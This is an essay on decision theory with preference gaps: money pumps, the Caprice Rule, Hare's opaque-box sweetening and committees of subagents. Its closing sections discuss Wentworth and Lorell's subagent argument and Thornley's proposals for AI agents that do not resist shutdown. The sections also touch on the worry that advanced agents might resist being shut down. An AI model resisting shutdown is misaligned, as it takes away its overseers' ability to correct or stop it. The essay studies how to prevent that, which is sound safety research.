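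In the open-lid sequence, you may swap A+ for B, but you may not then swap B for A, because you gave up A+. You therefore end up with A+ or B. If you start with A and can reach A+ by way of B, the rule requires you to do so, but Espinoza's proposal does not. The rule also forbids the third trade in the cycle that Bales and colleagues describe. That trade would leave you with A and ten cents less than you started with. In the holiday puzzle, you must take the safari, because scuba alone is worse than scuba with the money, which you could have had.

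The rule also keeps an agent from losing the dollar for nothing when the boxes are closed. An agent who is allowed to refuse the bonus can swap the right box and its dollar for the left box. The rule then forbids it to accept the right box without the dollar, which is worse in both states than what it started with.

The rule restricts your choices based on past options, but it doesn't fill the gap in your preferences. One complaint is that it does so bit by bit, because once you have swapped A+ for B, you will refuse A, as if you had come to prefer B. But someone who preferred B to A+ would refuse to go back to A+, whereas you may go back, because A+ is not worse than anything you have turned down. You may also choose differently the next time someone offers you A+ or B.

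A more serious complaint is that the rule conflicts with Separability. If two people each hold B and are offered A, only the one who used to have A+ would have to refuse. The rule also requires some knowledge. To follow its backward-looking part, you only have to remember what you have turned down, but to reach A+ by way of B you have to know that the second trade is coming, or at least how likely it is. Someone who keeps A because they never suspected they could get A+ has been unlucky, and it is hard to see this as a failure of rationality.

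### What a money pump has to assume

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a standard that Peterson's argument can't meet. A money-pump argument must show that otherwise rational agents who violate a requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what decisions they faced. This is plausible for agents with cyclic preferences. An agent with preference gaps might pay but isn't forced to, and one that follows the Caprice Rule won't.

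Whether an agent with preference gaps would make a losing series of trades, and not just might, depends on how it chooses when it has no preference. Suppose you toss a coin to decide on any offer that you neither prefer nor disprefer, and forget each trade as soon as you have made it. A trader repeatedly offers to swap your A+ for B, your B for A, and your A plus ten cents for A+. On average you will need two offers to give up A+, two more to give up B, and one to buy A+ back, so you will lose ten cents every five offers, or about two dollars in a hundred. But the loss comes from the forgetting as much as from the gaps. If you remembered giving up A+, you could still toss a coin over trading A+ for B, but then refuse to trade B for A.

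Gustafsson uses a principle of precaution to argue that there is a money pump for completeness that forces agents to lose. Roughly, the principle is that you should avoid a situation in which you could make yourself worse off but not better off. In our sequence, this means you should not swap A+ for B if the next offer will be A, because you might accept it. But you would be in full control of that later choice and could keep B. Precaution makes sense if you don't trust your later self, as when someone trying to stop smoking avoids buying cigarettes. If you know that you will follow the Caprice Rule, you don't need the precaution.

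The argument also assumes Separability or something close to it. If you may take your past choices into account, you can refuse A because you used to have A+, and the pump stops. Thornley objects that money-pump arguments are often presented as theorems when they depend on substantive assumptions, and he thinks the crucial assumption in the argument for completeness is probably false. He also notes that philosophers usually conclude that rational agents must have complete preferences, while people who work on AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have them. The second conclusion further assumes that such agents could not keep their preference gaps and avoid losses by following a policy like the Caprice Rule.

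### Does the threat of loss favour taking the bonus?

Without a rule that connects their choices, people can lose money whether or not they accept prospectism. Someone who may refuse the bonus can also lose money when the boxes are closed and the coin is fair, but that is a small difference. It would be odd to accept prospectism because it prevents this loss, when it allows the same loss with a die or with the lids open.

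Under the Caprice Rule, neither side has to end up with a dominated result, but the rule doesn't settle whether to take the bonus. It tells you to avoid results that are worse than others you could have had, and the two sides disagree about whether the left box is worse than the right box with its dollar. If you rank gambles by their expected utility on each completion, the left box is worse, and the rule forbids it. If you compare the boxes state by state, the left box isn't worse, and the rule allows it. Someone who wants to refuse the bonus should therefore state the rule in terms of their own preferences between gambles rather than expected utilities.

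The rule does less for people who defend refusal by giving up transitivity, as Doody recommends. In his two-button example, a series of trades costs an agent ten dollars, and the agent prefers to make the last two. If it makes the last trade, it ends up with something worse than it began with, and if it refuses, it keeps something worse than what it just turned down. The rule forbids both, so the agent can follow it only by foreseeing the trades and refusing the first one. An agent that merely has gaps never ends up in this position, because its preferences don't form a cycle.

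Deferentialism keeps preferences transitive, so a deferentialist can refuse the bonus, follow the Caprice Rule, and never end up with a dominated result or have to act against a preference. The threat of loss is therefore a reason to consider what you have already turned down, or to plan ahead, but not a reason to prefer the box with the dollar when you face only one choice.

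## What should a committee of subagents do when it cannot see which option it holds?

An agent with preference gaps resembles a committee whose members can each block a change. Here the members are the utility functions *u1* and *u2*. Member 1 prefers A, member 2 prefers B, and the dollar is worth 1 to both. The committee prefers one option to another only when both members do. Suppose it holds the closed left box, and the host offers to swap it for the right box and its dollar. As before, the right box holds B if the coin landed heads and A if it landed tails.

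| | Left box | Right box with the dollar | Gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, heads | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Member 1, tails | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Member 1, on average | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Member 2, heads | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Member 2, tails | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Member 2, on average | 5 | 6 | 1 |

If the members vote while the lids are shut, they both expect to gain 1, so they agree to swap. This is prospectism's answer.

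If the host opens the boxes before the vote, the swap fails because member 1 vetoes it on heads and member 2 vetoes it on tails. It also fails if the boxes stay closed but the members vote separately on heads and on tails, under a rule that the swap needs both votes in at least one case. The committee then does not prefer the right box on either heads or tails, so the never-worse principle allows it to keep the left one.

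Both members would vote to keep the lids shut. Because each can veto the other, looking inside leaves them with the left box and an average of 5, while voting blind gets them an average of 6. A member who could decide alone would want to look inside first, because it could then take its favourite item every time, for an average of 10.5.

### Agreement before and after the facts are known

Economists face a similar choice when a policy has uncertain effects on many people. They can look for agreement about people's prospects (ex ante) or about the actual outcomes (ex post). Under the ex ante Pareto principle, you should choose an alternative if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any other alternative does, so the committee must swap. Ex post agreement favours neither box, because one member loses whichever way the coin landed.

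Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that the ex ante principle is sometimes wrong. In their main example, two children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless Teresa, a stranger, treats them. She has two medicines and must give both children the same one. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight (a utility of 0.8). The second lets one child keep excellent sight (1) and leaves the other severely impaired (0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the lucky one.

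The risky medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so a guardian who thought only of one child would choose it. But Teresa also cares about inequality. If she knew which child would be the lucky one, whether Adam or Bill, she would choose the medicine that leaves both at 0.8. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose that medicine even before she knows. They rely on a principle of full information: if you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the state turned out to be, you should already rank them that way.

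They extend the principle in two ways. If full information might lead you to disprefer one option but never the other, you should choose the other. If you would be indifferent in every state, you should be indifferent now. Neither extension covers the committee, which would have a preference gap in both states. Covering it would take a further premise, that an agent who would have a gap in every state may have one now, and defenders and critics of the never-worse principle already dispute that premise.

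Teresa's case also differs from the committee's in a way that favours taking the dollar. Her risky medicine creates an inequality that the other medicine avoids, whereas both of Hare's boxes leave one member ahead of the other by 10. On heads, the right box gives the members 1 and 11, and the left box gives them 10 and 0. Someone who was impartial between the members and could measure their utilities on one scale would prefer the right box on heads, because it is equivalent to the left box with the members' places exchanged and 1 added for each. They would prefer it on tails for the same reason, so the principle of full information would require the swap. Katie Steele's example of the twins' gifts uses this reasoning, and a committee can resist it only if nobody can compare one member's stakes with the other's.

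Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle does not settle the choice when Adam is the only child, because Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the safe one if she knew he wouldn't. Each committee member is in that position when it considers only its own stakes, so the principle gives it no reason to stop voting by expected utility. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that Teresa may well have good reason to do what both people prefer if she is their agent and each has asked her to promote his expected interests. A committee that exists to act for its members is more like that agent than like a stranger handing out medicine.

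### Who has a vote?

According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve cite, anyone who follows the ex ante Pareto principle and ranks gambles by expected social welfare must give each person's utility a fixed weight. A committee that filled its gaps this way would give member 1's utility a weight of *w* and member 2's a weight of 1 − *w*. Its gain from the swap would be *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 1 = 1, whatever the value of *w*.

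Under deferentialism, the weights can depend on the coin. If all the weight goes to member 1 on heads and to member 2 on tails, swapping loses 9 either way. We can think of this as giving a vote to an extra member, "whoever prefers what is in the left box", who is member 1 on heads and member 2 on tails.

In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani argues that the principle is incompletely defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how we pick the person out. Adam's prospects under the risky medicine are an even chance of 1 or 0.65, but the prospects of "the child who will end up worse off" are a certain 0.65. On the reading she finds more promising, an option is better for everyone only if it is better however we pick the people out. By that test, the swap isn't better for everyone on the committee, because it is worse for whoever prefers what is in the left box.

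When two people vote, though, each knows which person he is, and no vote goes to "whoever prefers what is in the left box." So a unanimous vote gives two friends a strong reason to take the dollar. It gives a weaker reason to one person torn between two careers, because *u1* and *u2* are then only ways that person could settle the matter. Treating *u1* as a single member who votes on both states already assumes that the person must settle it the same way after heads as after tails, which deferentialists deny.

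The committee example therefore can't settle the dispute about individuals by itself, but it makes the deferentialist's position look less natural. If members can swap preferences depending on the state, one of them might value Lottie's scooter more when the card is a club than when it is red, and so vote against the ticket with twice the chance of winning, which no real committee member does.

### Members who disagree about the odds

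The vote on closed boxes succeeds because both members think the coin is fair. Suppose instead that the host placed the items by a method nobody has seen, and let *p1* and *p2* be the members' probabilities that the right box holds A. Then:

Member 1's expected gain from swapping = 20 × *p1* − 9

Member 2's expected gain from swapping = 11 − 20 × *p2*

Member 1 accepts only if *p1* is above 0.45, and member 2 accepts only if *p2* is below 0.55. If they share a probability, both accept exactly when prospectism requires the bonus, but this may not hold if their probabilities differ.

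| *p1* | *p2* | Member 1's gain | Member 2's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | both accept |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | member 1 vetoes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | −1 | member 2 vetoes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | −1 | both refuse |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 5 | 5 | both accept |

In the fourth row, the members unanimously refuse the dollar because each thinks its favourite is probably in the left box. They can't both be right. If they agreed on any one probability, at least one of them would want to swap, since every number is above 0.45 or below 0.55. The unanimity in the last row is no better founded, because each member expects its favourite to be in the right box and would take that box even if the dollar were in the left one.

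Economists call this kind of agreement spurious, because the members reach the same preference from beliefs that contradict each other. It gives the committee little reason to act. If the members shared their beliefs and reasons, they might settle on a single probability, and if they met in the middle, the fourth row would become the first. A committee should therefore settle its beliefs before it counts votes on gambles. If it can't, there may be no good way to vote on them. Social choice theorists have shown that when members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, a committee generally can't respect every unanimous preference and also maximize expected utility with a single probability function.

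### A committee that orders pizza

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once argued that an agent with preference gaps could be viewed as a committee of utility maximizers, and that nobody could exploit such an agent. He changed his mind after Nate Soares pointed out that the members could make contracts with one another. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the revised argument. A practical reason for writing it was Thornley's proposal to use preference gaps to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown, which he later presented in *The Shutdown Problem*.

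In their example, the two of them, John and David, form a committee that has to share a pizza. They start with cheese. From time to time someone offers to exchange their pizza for one with another topping, and they accept only if both prefer it.

| | John's utility | David's utility | Chance under the veto rule | Chance under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
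| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The utilities come from the essay. The chances follow if John and David get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. An offer of the topping they already have changes nothing.

John and David both like pepperoni more than mushroom. David likes anchovy more than either topping, and John likes it less than either. The committee therefore prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two, just as you prefer A+ to A and have a gap between B and each of the other two. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with this pattern strongly incomplete.

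John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. Before the offers start, they could agree to give up these vetoes. If they then made both exchanges equally often, they would have anchovy as often as before and pepperoni more often in place of mushroom, so both would gain.

But the two exchanges may not come up equally often. With three offers, if both men always gave up their vetoes, the chance of anchovy would fall from 16.8 to 15.2 per cent, to David's disadvantage. If only John gave up his, it would rise to 22.4 per cent, to John's disadvantage. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having John always give up his veto and David give up his with a probability of 7/9, decided by a random draw made in advance. The chance of anchovy then stays at exactly 16.8 per cent, and 4.8 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni. Each man's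 expected utility rises from 3.024 to 3.072.

After the draw, the committee has a complete ranking of the toppings. If David gave up his veto, the ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he didn't, pepperoni and anchovy tie, because the committee won't exchange either for the other. Wentworth and Lorell claim that for any strongly incomplete preferences over finitely many states, a random agreement can similarly move probability from a state the committee likes less to one it likes more, without changing anything else. They also argue that a utility function can represent preferences that aren't strongly incomplete, because every remaining lack of preference behaves like a tie. If both claims are right, a committee that makes all the agreements it has reason to make becomes a single utility maximizer.

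### The agreement is another opaque sweetening

John and David gain on average, but they never end up with a topping that both of them prefer to the one the veto rule would have given them. If one of the three offers is sausage, they end up with sausage under both the veto rule and the agreement. Otherwise, if the first topping they accept is pepperoni, they keep it either way. If it is anchovy, they end up with anchovy under the veto rule, and anchovy or pepperoni under the agreement. If it is mushroom and nobody later offers pepperoni, they end up with mushroom under the veto rule, and mushroom or anchovy under the agreement. If someone does later offer pepperoni, they end up with pepperoni under the veto rule, and pepperoni or anchovy under the agreement. So whatever the offers and the draw, the two procedures give them either the same topping or two toppings between which the committee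 has a gap.

This has the same structure as Hare's game. The agreement has the better prospect, and both members would vote for it in advance, but the committee does not prefer the agreement's result in any state. Prospectism requires the committee to sign, while the never-worse principle allows it to refuse. Wentworth and Lorell's argument that a committee has reason to fill its gaps is therefore no stronger than the argument for taking the dollar. Someone who thinks you may leave the dollar can also say that John and David may keep their vetoes.

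This answer is not very attractive for the two men, because each cares about his own dinner and expects to do better under the agreement. As with the boxes, it is more plausible for one person with a preference gap than for two people who have to share.

The agreement also has to bind the members. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John will want his veto back. In Hare's game, the closed lids keep the agreement in force, because nobody learns which member has lost until it is too late to back out.

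Wentworth and Lorell call their argument a sketch and list several weaknesses. It assumes that the members have the same beliefs about which offers will come. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though they could also bet with each other or sell each other insurance. The argument also assumes that the members plan ahead when they sign but consider only the next pizza when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this could be realistic if a designer, or evolution, fixed the preferences in advance. Otherwise, each member should value a topping partly by what it might later be traded for.

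The members also need favours to exchange. A reader of the essay imagined John and David on a desert island, waiting for a boat with room for one of them. Neither would agree to let the other be rescued, because the one left behind would die and the other could never return the favour. Wentworth accepted that if some exchanges have no chance of occurring, the committee may not strictly gain by filling the gaps in its preferences, and may be indifferent between filling them and leaving them.

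### Thornley's reply

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way for an agent with gaps to choose, a short-sighted veto rule. Suppose the agent holds A and someone offers to swap it for B. Only if the agent accepts can it later exchange B for A+. Under the veto rule, the agent refuses B and is left with A. Under the Caprice Rule, it must not end up with A when it could have had A+, so it accepts B and may then keep B or exchange it for A+. It avoids the dominated result without making any agreement and still has no preference between A and B.

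He added that a short-sighted agent wouldn't know that it had missed A+, so the loss would give it no reason to change its preferences and fill the gaps. An agent that knows about the later offer can follow the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth answered that the important question is what the agent knows about future offers. John and David may think carefully about the future and still not know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. He thought the Caprice Rule relies on the agent knowing every trade in advance, as it does in simple examples.

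Thornley then extended the rule to uncertain offers. Suppose the agent holds A and can exchange it for B, with an even chance of then being able to exchange B for A+. If it plans to take A+ when it can, it should treat the first exchange as a gamble with an even chance of A+ or B. On *u1*, A is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.5. On *u2*, A is worth 0 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. The agent therefore has a preference gap between A and the gamble, and may keep A.

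Another participant objected that keeping A is a mistake, because the gamble might give the agent something it prefers to A and can't give it anything it likes less. Thornley rejected the principle behind this objection because it leads to cyclic preferences. Francis and Gustafsson refute the same principle with their circle of three gambles, so he seems right about this case.

But an agent that follows the Caprice Rule could still gain from an agreement among its subagents. Suppose it will make only one choice, and a coin decides whether that choice is between A and B or between A+ and B. If it has a preferential gap between the options, it tosses a coin of its own to choose. It could instead plan to take B in the first case and A+ in the second.

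| | A | A+ | B | Expected utility on *u1* | Expected utility on *u2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin either way | 25% | 25% | 50% | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Take B over A, and A+ over B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The plan moves 25 percentage points from A to A+ and leaves the chance of B unchanged, so both members gain. The agent has turned nothing down, so its past choices don't rule out the tosses. The Caprice Rule would forbid them only if the agent applied it in advance to complete plans, including plans to toss coins. Such an agent would act here as if it ranked B between A and A+, much as Wentworth and Lorell predicted. But an agent that follows the never-worse principle could still toss its coins, because there is no state in which it would prefer the plan's outcome to the one it gets by tossing. Whether foresight pushes an agent to act as if it had no preference gaps therefore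 depends on whether it judges plans by their prospects.

Thornley accepted part of the argument. He agreed with Wentworth and Lorell that a far-sighted designer may have reason to fill in the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but he thinks this depends on which offers the designer expects. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. Either choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, or choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, and the two cases are equally likely. Whichever item the designer makes the agent choose, it has an even chance of missing a bonus. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 for the offer of A+ and 0.4 for the offer of B+, making the agent choose B lowers the chance of missing a bonus to 0.4. But it also changes how often the agent ends up with each item, which may matter more.

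He also conceded that an agent with a gap may have no reason to keep it. An agent that prefers one thing to another will usually resist losing that preference, because it would then choose things it now likes less. If it fills a gap with a preference, its new choices won't be worse by its present standards, so it may not mind the change. Tim L. Williamson argues that agents will often want to keep their gaps, because filling them would affect other choices in ways they now dislike. The two coin tosses show that an agent can also want to fill its gaps, at least if it votes on gambles.

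### A rule for agents that may be shut down

Thornley's work on shutdown contains a rule for gambles of this kind. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible courses of events) of the same length, where the length is the time until shutdown. He proves that such an agent, if it meets some further conditions, will be neutral about length, which means roughly that it never gives anything up to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* states the rule more exactly. Suppose two gambles give some probability to the same lengths. If the agent finds one gamble at least as good as the other given each length, and prefers it given at least one, it must choose that gamble. If A is an early shutdown and B a late one, the agent must take the dollar in Hare's game,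 because it prefers A+ to A and B+ to B. It must also take the dollar when the host rolls a die, because the rule ignores how likely each length is. Prospectism allows an agent with a wide gap to refuse the dollar in that case. Thornley argues that neutral agents would not resist shutdown and could still be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that the case for accepting this loss needs more evidence that agents would resist shutdown when it mattered most.
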